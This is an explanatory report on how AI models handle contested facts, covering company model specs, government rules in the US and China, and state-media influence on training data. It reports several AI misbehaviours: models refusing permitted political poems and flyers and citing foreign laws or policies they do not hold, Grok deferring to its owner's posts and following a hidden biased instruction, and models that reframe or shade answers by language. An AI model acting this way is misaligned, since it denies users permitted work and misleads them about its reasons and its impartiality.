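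OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". When there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly and avoid false neutrality. When there are several significant views, they should give each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good its evidence is. Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but in the spring of 2020 most health agencies accepted a view of COVID-19 that the evidence did not support. The rule doesn't mention official bodies, so the model has to judge whether the CDC is still a reliable source.

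OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company dropped most of its detailed advice on style, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that answering questions objectively remains one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not adopt one based on a guess about what someone wants to hear. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view. By the same rule, a parent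 who has complained about vaccines in earlier conversations should get the same answer about autism as anyone else.

In August, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). For example, the question "Which vaccine causes autism?" rests on the false premise that one does, and a model that only tried to be helpful might name one.

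The two companies differ more on what other businesses may do with their models. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that developers can override. In one of its 2025 examples, the model follows a developer's instruction to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, although the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI bans some kinds of intentional deception in its usage policies, and does not let third parties bias ChatGPT itself in ways that would stop users from forming informed opinions. Anthropic lets businesses rename Claude or restrict what it discusses, but they may not have it give false information that could deceive users or endanger their health.

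In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want models to act on the company's own idea of what benefits humanity, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI can't stay out of factual disputes in the same way. A model can present several views on euthanasia without choosing one, but doing the same on whether vaccines cause autism would suggest to parents that the evidence is evenly balanced.

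The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that several rules would support the same answer in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A health agency whose new page contradicts the research would be a good hard case to add.

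Models also don't always follow the rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. In OpenAI's earlier tests of compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That score covers everything from privacy to tone, so it doesn't show how often the models got their facts right.

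### Grok and its owner's posts

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has relied more visibly on standing instructions. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had orders to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed it. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions, and started publishing them.

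By July 2025, Grok's published instructions were to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The instructions gave official bodies no special standing. Grok's answer to a question about vaccines and autism would depend largely on how it interpreted them. The requirement that claims be well substantiated favours the Danish studies, but a search for all sides would turn up a handful of determined critics as well as the researchers, and a reader could easily take the two groups for equals.

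Grok 4 came out that month, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". Willison found nothing in its instructions that told it to do this. xAI later explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but had been built by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

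Problems like the February episode are easier to prevent, because outsiders can find a bad instruction if the company publishes them. In July, nobody had designated Musk as an authority. Training had apparently led the model to agree with its owner, so a company can publish every instruction and still not know whose views its model follows. People found out because Grok displayed its searches. Musk's posts were also a poor source, regardless of his politics, because when millions of people rely on a model that relies on one man, their agreement adds no evidence, as with the followers of Goldman's guru.

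### Rulebooks that certify and rulebooks that protect

Grok's makers had to decide when a speaker's identity should matter. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that every AI company needs public rules about this, and contrasts two kinds of rulebook. A "Platonic" one rests on the assumption that its writers already know the correct standard. It certifies claims through approved methods, sources and institutions, and an audit checks whether the model's answers match. It also requires the model to judge arguments only on their merits, whoever makes them.

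A "Liberal" rulebook, in Loi's sense, sets out procedures that keep inquiry going, without assuming that anyone has the final standard. The model should show its reasons and sources, represent disagreements fairly, and revise its answers in response to good arguments but not mere pressure. Loi adapts a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to decide which rules belong in the rulebook. A rule is acceptable if nobody who wants a cooperative, self-correcting search for truth could reasonably reject it.

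Loi's interest in the subject came from evidence that models already treat sources inconsistently. In an informal audit, he had models rate short policy arguments from 0 to 1 and changed only the name of the supposed author. In one run, an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when attributed to a Social Democrat, because the position didn't fit her party. In another, an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to a well-known fiscal conservative. The model's explanation was that he would have needed strong grounds to change his mind. Its explanations included no rule for when an unexpected position should lower a score and when it should raise it.

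He then ran a larger study with a plan registered in advance. Five chat models and a separate evaluation system gave 2,976 usable ratings to six texts about American AI policy, the German debt limit and Swiss nuclear power. Each rating came from a fresh request, so the model couldn't compare the authors. These are the average scores that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave to two of the texts, under the names of an anti-war group and a Republican student organisation.

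| | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Attributing the national-security text to CODEPINK lowered Sol's score for it by 0.28, but the same name made almost no difference to the civil-rights text. A general prejudice against CODEPINK would have lowered both scores by about the same amount, and a better civil-rights text would have gained equally under both names, so neither explains the result. Sol's written evaluation of the national-security text included a doubt that CODEPINK had really made the argument. That doubt about the label was sensible, but it didn't justify a lower score for the strength of the same words.

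The study has no ratings of unsigned texts, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered scores or the College Republicans' name raised them. The effect also varied between models. Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each showed clear effects in at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o's effects were small on every pair tested. All the texts argued for policies, and models may behave differently on factual questions.

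Loi accepts that models sometimes need to consider who the author is. They can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but they mostly have to take reports of an experiment on trust. He wants them to treat three questions separately: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really made the argument. For the CDC's new page, the answers would be that the argument was weak, that the CDC's credibility on vaccines had fallen since new leaders took over, and that the CDC certainly wrote the page. A model that reported each answer separately would let a parent disagree with one without rejecting the others.

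He also thinks models should give extra credit to people who speak against their own interests or known views, provided that they really stand to lose something by it. Kennedy's department published a page casting doubt on vaccines, as anyone would have expected. If it had instead reviewed the evidence and reaffirmed that there was no link, that statement would have been stronger evidence than the same statement from his predecessors.

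Loi's Platonic rulebook requires judging arguments without regard to who is speaking, yet relying on approved institutions to certify claims. A company could easily adopt one rule without the other, so the contrast between his two rulebooks is less tidy than he makes it. Loi grants that a more sophisticated version could include detailed rules about sources, but doubts that anyone could write enough of them in advance. Anthropic's line about official bodies is close to his Liberal approach, while YouTube's ban on videos that contradict health authorities is a good example of the Platonic one.

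The Liberal rulebook also doesn't settle who decides whether an objection is reasonable. Vaccine critics would argue that they can reasonably reject any rule that gives their studies little weight. Loi has not yet tested whether models that follow his principles give better answers, and he accepts that two models could both follow them and reach different conclusions. That would be inconvenient for a parent who wanted an answer. But it has one advantage over a certified list, because models that reach their conclusions separately are less likely to all be wrong at once.

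### Judging the models from outside

Companies write these rules for themselves, and several researchers have proposed outside checks. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, suggests holding AI systems to a stricter standard than people. We usually blame people for lying, which depends on what they believed, and it is hard to establish what an AI system believes. The paper therefore proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Institutions would test systems before release and judge their statements afterwards.

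The proposal came with a warning that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. The vaccine claim shows how this might happen even if nobody changed the rules. An institution set up in 2024 might well have used the CDC's website as its reference for medical questions. From November 2025, it would have had grounds to find a model negligent for telling parents that vaccines do not cause autism. An honest institution could make a similar mistake. In April 2020, a model that called COVID-19 airborne would have contradicted the WHO, and an evaluator could easily have found it negligent.

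Capture would also do more damage here than in most expert bodies. A few models answer questions for a large share of the public, so a single ruling could change what all of them tell people within days. Evans and colleagues thought the earliest standards might matter most because they would set precedents.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research ask what would justify extending the dependence on experts that Hardwig described to AI. They focus mainly on systems that pursue knowledge on their own and change what everyone else reads, for example by running experiments or writing news reports. They fear that people will lose the skills to check such systems, that human peer review of AI work will become obsolete, and that shared knowledge will drift away from human standards.

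One proposal is that AI systems should earn trust by showing that they are competent, that others can prove them wrong, and that they behave with intellectual virtue. Technical records would support this by showing where information came from. The proposal also includes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience and efforts to align AI systems with human goals for knowledge.

Some of these proposals need much less central authority than others. If a model cites the Danish vaccine study, anyone can open the study and check whether it supports the answer. If a provenance record shows that a sentence came from the CDC's revised page, a reader can look up what the page said before. Testing competence without an arbiter is harder, because someone has to write the answer key. On vaccines and autism, the examiners would have to choose between the two versions of the CDC's page or write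 their own answer, and a company whose model failed the test would question their authority to do so.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Some claims can be checked without an answer key. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language so precise that a computer program can check whether each step follows from the ones before it. The program applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. People still have to trust the checking program, but it can be fairly short, and they can test it on thousands of other proofs.

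On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used such theories successfully for decades without a proof that they made complete mathematical sense. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

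A committee was still useful because a checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Suppose someone tries to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but mistakenly defines a prime as any number that can't be divided by two. The computer will accept a valid proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers. Similarly, someone who understands quantum field theory has to judge whether the formal definitions describe what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, and whether the theorem is the one they wanted. This is a much smaller job than checking every step of the proof, and other experts can repeat it.

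The experts also had to judge matters that no checker covers. Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues concluded in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. People also had to work out how much of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem the proof had solved. The problem's second half, about a property called the mass gap, was still open in late November.

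This method works only partly for medical claims. A computer with access to the Danish records could repeat every calculation in the vaccine study, but it could not confirm that doctors had diagnosed the children correctly or that vaccinated and unvaccinated families were similar enough to compare.

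## Government rules on what AI models say is true

A computer can check a proof, but most questions people ask AI models can't be settled with one. Companies write their own rules for how their models answer such questions, and governments have begun to add theirs. American rules mostly cover models that the federal government buys, while Chinese rules cover almost every model offered to the public.

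### Truth as a condition of sale

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

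Trump could point to some real failures. One company's model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when people asked for pictures of them. Google suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised images like these. A model that alters historical figures to meet a diversity target might also misreport a statistic, and a civil servant using it to summarise evidence might not notice. Supporters can also argue that the government is acting as a customer, and is no more censoring anyone than a hospital that refuses to buy thermometers that read two degrees too high.

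But the order names only one side's dogma, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort a model's answers. Some claims about these subjects can be tested. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented job applications to American employers. Applicants with typically white names got 50% more calls than equally qualified applicants with typically black names. Under the first principle, a model asked about hiring discrimination should mention this result, but an official could treat that answer as a breach of the second.

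Vought (2025), who runs the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, and left the judging to each agency. Sellers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of any tests for political bias, and any changes made to satisfy a government other than the federal one.

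The memo's example of a bias test is a pair of prompts on a political topic. An agency might ask a model to argue for a higher minimum wage and then against one, and compare the results. This is a reasonable test of even-handedness, but it doesn't test truth, because a model that argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would pass.

If a seller refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller the cost of removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) was adding the principles to its contracts by May.

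In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Companies objected, and GSA published a milder version in June. Under the June version, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would have to tell a seller in writing what was wrong, disclose enough to explain the decision to the seller, and give it a chance to fix the problem. The June version also drops the reference to DEI, as Vought's memo had. The clause was apparently still a draft in early December.

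These protections against an arbitrary official are sensible, but they don't say what an agency should compare a model's answers with. The health department is one of the agencies covered, and since November 2025 its website has said that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. An employee there could report a model for denying that vaccines cause autism, and the department would judge the complaint. The seller could produce the Danish studies and, if it lost the contract, go to court, but many companies would find it easier to change the answer.

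### When does a state law require a false answer?

Trump's second order, signed on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the commerce department to list the most burdensome of these laws, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs". States with listed laws would lose some federal money for broadband. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was told to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

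The order cited as an example a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it said might force models to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. Whether a law does this depends on which part of a decision it regulates. Suppose a bank's model correctly estimates that 5% of applicants from one group and 10% from another will fail to repay a loan. If a law requires the bank to lend to equal shares of both groups, the bank can use different cut-offs without changing the estimates. The law forces the model to give false results only if it requires the same estimate for both groups. A company that fears a lawsuit might still adjust the estimates because that is easier to defend, so the order's concern has some basis.

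The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It argued in its announcement that companies may deceive customers if they distort a model's answers to serve undisclosed ideological goals. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the test is whether a company steers answers towards hidden aims and away from what users request or reasonably expect. Ordinary mistakes don't count, and a company can protect itself by disclosing its aims.

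This is partly ordinary consumer protection, since it punishes sellers who promise one product and deliver another. People who thought Grok was giving them an impartial answer had a fair complaint when it looked up Elon Musk's opinions first. A disclosure rule would also let companies with different views build different models, as long as customers knew what they were getting.

The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected that the plan would make the FTC an arbiter of accuracy and conflicts with the constitutional protection of free speech. The FTC could reply that it would judge only whether companies kept their promises. That reply works well for a hidden instruction to favour one party, but less well when a company trains its model to follow medical consensus and the government thinks the consensus is ideological.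 To show that the company had suppressed an accurate answer, the FTC would first have to decide what the accurate answer was.

The FTC's claim that federal law overrides state laws looks weaker. Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) argues that the FTC makes no real case for it, and notes that Colorado has repealed and replaced the law in question. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* describes the FTC as otherwise retreating from cases that might burden AI companies. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the statement was apparently still a proposal in early December. Even a final version would not be a binding rule, and the FTC would have to bring a case against a company and prove it. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys it.

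### China tests the answers before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Companies that offer a model to the public must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values the Communist Party announced in 2012, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. They must also stop the model from producing pornography, ethnic hatred, false and harmful information, and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Organisations that use a model only internally are exempt.

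A draft that April would have required everything a model produced to be "true and accurate", which no developer could have promised. The final measures require developers to take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. But this duty can conflict with the political ones. For example, an accurate account of how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 would violate the political duties.

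Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company has to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator. A technical standard from early 2024 describes the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to the theft of trade secrets. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

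Two further sets of questions test when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers. This may be why researchers now see models shift from refusing to reframing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports this shift in models that interpret pictures. Reframing is harder for users to notice than refusal, which shows them that there is something the model won't discuss.

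The company can run these tests itself or hire someone else to, but officials decide whether the results are good enough. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models, and that some companies needed months to pass. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered with the national regulator.

A company that later finds illegal content must remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and other laws allow fines or prosecution. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked. The measures are still officially interim.

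| | US government purchases | FTC proposal | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges | The agency buying the model | The FTC, then the courts | The internet regulator |
| Test | Sellers' documents, and bias tests if the agency wants them | Whether the company hid an aim that distorts answers | Set questions with pass marks, before release |
| Penalty | Loss of the contract and removal costs | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Anything from a warning to suspension |

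Chinese officials defend the measures by saying they give equal weight to development and security. Testing can catch a model that helps scammers before millions of people use it, and small companies can see from the published pass marks what they have to achieve. The limit on refusals also protects users from models that avoid every awkward subject. A government might reasonably not want its citizens to learn about their country from models trained mostly on English text.

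None of this requires the government to judge answers about itself. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that models pick up from society and restrictions that a state orders companies to impose. It treats China's rules as an extension of the country's internet censorship. The American rules have a narrower reach, and companies can challenge them in an independent court. A Chinese developer who thinks a forbidden answer is true has no comparable way to argue for it.

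### State media in the training data

Governments can also influence models that they don't regulate, including American ones. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces how this happens through five studies of China and a sixth that compares 37 countries.

The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for overlap with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with these articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and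 institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest had been copied elsewhere, so a company could block every official Chinese site and still collect most of the material.

Companies don't publish what they train on, so the second study tested the models for traces of state-coordinated media. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of such media, gave commercial models the first ten words, and asked them to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. They had probably seen the phrases in training.

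The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers gave Llama 2, a model anyone can download, extra training on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

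Any Chinese text might make a model friendlier to China, so the researchers also trained copies on ordinary web pages and on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates. Both had an effect, but the scripted articles' was stronger. This is the best evidence in the paper that the government's own wording matters, though nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

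### The same question in two languages

A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when someone writes to it in Chinese. If state media influence the model, its answers about China should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each was originally written in. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would have by guessing.

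The researchers then used a model as the judge to extend the comparison to other countries. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. On questions about China, larger models showed a bigger gap. The judge picked the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For Claude, the figures were 68.8% for Sonnet and 88.2% for Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked, mostly of ChatGPT.

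The sixth study covered countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a language, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Norway. The less free a country's press, the more a model favoured those in power when answering in that country's language rather than in English. The pattern also held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese.

All the models in the paper are now old. Solomon Messing, one of the seven who wrote it, repeated the main tests on current models and found that they memorise more state-media phrases than the old ones did. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, GPT-5.5 still shows the pattern clearly after two years of progress.

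The comparison between countries can't prove that state media are the cause, since countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. People who fear arrest may also write less criticism online, so a model would have less of it to learn from even if the state published nothing. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control explains the results of all six better than anything else.

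More importantly for judging truth, they measured how favourable an answer was, and a favourable answer can be accurate. Answers in English aren't a neutral standard either. If an American newspaper exaggerates a failure of Chinese policy, the answer in Chinese might be more accurate. But a model that gives different accounts of the same government in two languages is wrong or incomplete in at least one of them, and most users will see only one account.

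Official text in a local language can also do some good. In a smaller test of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way. A Danish parent who asks in Danish which vaccines a baby needs should probably get Denmark's schedule. If the model names the Danish health authority, the parent can see where the answer comes from. The Chinese scripts are a problem because the model repeats them as its own description of the world.

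AI models that search the web can draw on state media even when their training text didn't include it. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that seven AI systems gave 16.7% of their citations to state-controlled outlets when asked in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% when asked in English. Prompts in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as prompts in English. Some of this is unavoidable because in some languages there is little else to find. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, estimates that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China has subjected to mass detention.

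### Refusing to criticise governments abroad

Models can also apply a government's restrictions to people in other countries. In July 2026 the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reported tests of ten models from six companies. Testers using an internet address in Australia asked for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it.

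Some models cited foreign law when they refused requests. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce a flyer that broke Thailand's law against insulting the king, although Thailand has little power to enforce that law against someone in Australia. Other models claimed to have a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then criticised Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning any such policy. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so these statements don't show what caused the refusals.

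Caution may explain part of the difference. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because protesters there might get hurt or arrested. That advice is reasonable for someone in Tehran, but the same danger doesn't justify refusing to write a poem for someone in Sydney. However, a model often has no information about where its user is or where the poem will end up.

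The Board tested the models with only seven questions, and it can't say whether the cause of its results was training text, safety training or a deliberate rule. Meta funds the Board and made some of the models, so other researchers should repeat the work. The Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models' answers, and to tell users when a law or official pressure is the reason for a refusal. American agencies, but not ordinary users, can already ask for some of this information under Vought's memo, which covers changes made to satisfy foreign governments.

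### Split facts and shared mistakes

Gregory Asmolov, who studies digital media, argued in 2026 that national AI models may give people in different countries different standards of fact. When these people disagreed in the past, they could often appeal to the same encyclopedia or measurements. If each of them asks a model built under their own government's rules, each will get a fluent answer that supports their government's position, and may take it for neutral.

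There is some evidence of such a split. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' ratings of political figures differ with the region a model comes from and the language it uses. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both Chinese and English, so the effect also reaches people who ask it about Chinese politics in English.

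AI models from different countries could split over Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that the two countries' state media take opposite positions on it. A good model would say both that Russia controls the peninsula and that the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11 in 2014 to affirm Ukraine's borders, since these answer separate questions. A Russian and a Ukrainian could accept both statements and still disagree about what should happen next. If each country's model reported only one, the two people would no longer share even the facts of the dispute.

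Making everyone use the same few models would not reliably solve this, since the *Nature* study found the split inside single American models. A company could remove the split by translating every question into English first, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence without removing it. It would also give every country the mistakes of English-language sources.

The opposite danger is that everyone gets the same wrong answer. Suppose one model answers yes/no questions for the whole world and gets 10% of them wrong. Nobody will hear a different answer from another model, so those mistakes could last a long time. Now suppose there are three models, each wrong 10% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They will disagree on 27% of questions, which will annoy people, but all three will be wrong on only 0.1%. Researchers could look for mistakes by checking the questions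 on which the models disagree.

National models would bring less of this benefit than the arithmetic implies. Models trained on much the same web pages share many mistakes, as people do when they learn from one source. Foreign models are less likely to repeat a state's deliberate errors, but those errors are concentrated on the subjects where the state least wants a second opinion. Disagreement between models also helps only people who can see it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and China requires foreign services to meet its own rules.

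Having several models is safer than having one if people can compare them. Differences between countries' models are most dangerous when a government both controls the answers and blocks the alternatives. People who have a choice can ask models from two countries the same political question, or ask one model in two languages, and check the sources where the answers differ. This takes little effort, but it won't catch a mistake that all the models share, like the one health agencies in many countries made in 2020 about whether COVID-19 was airborne.
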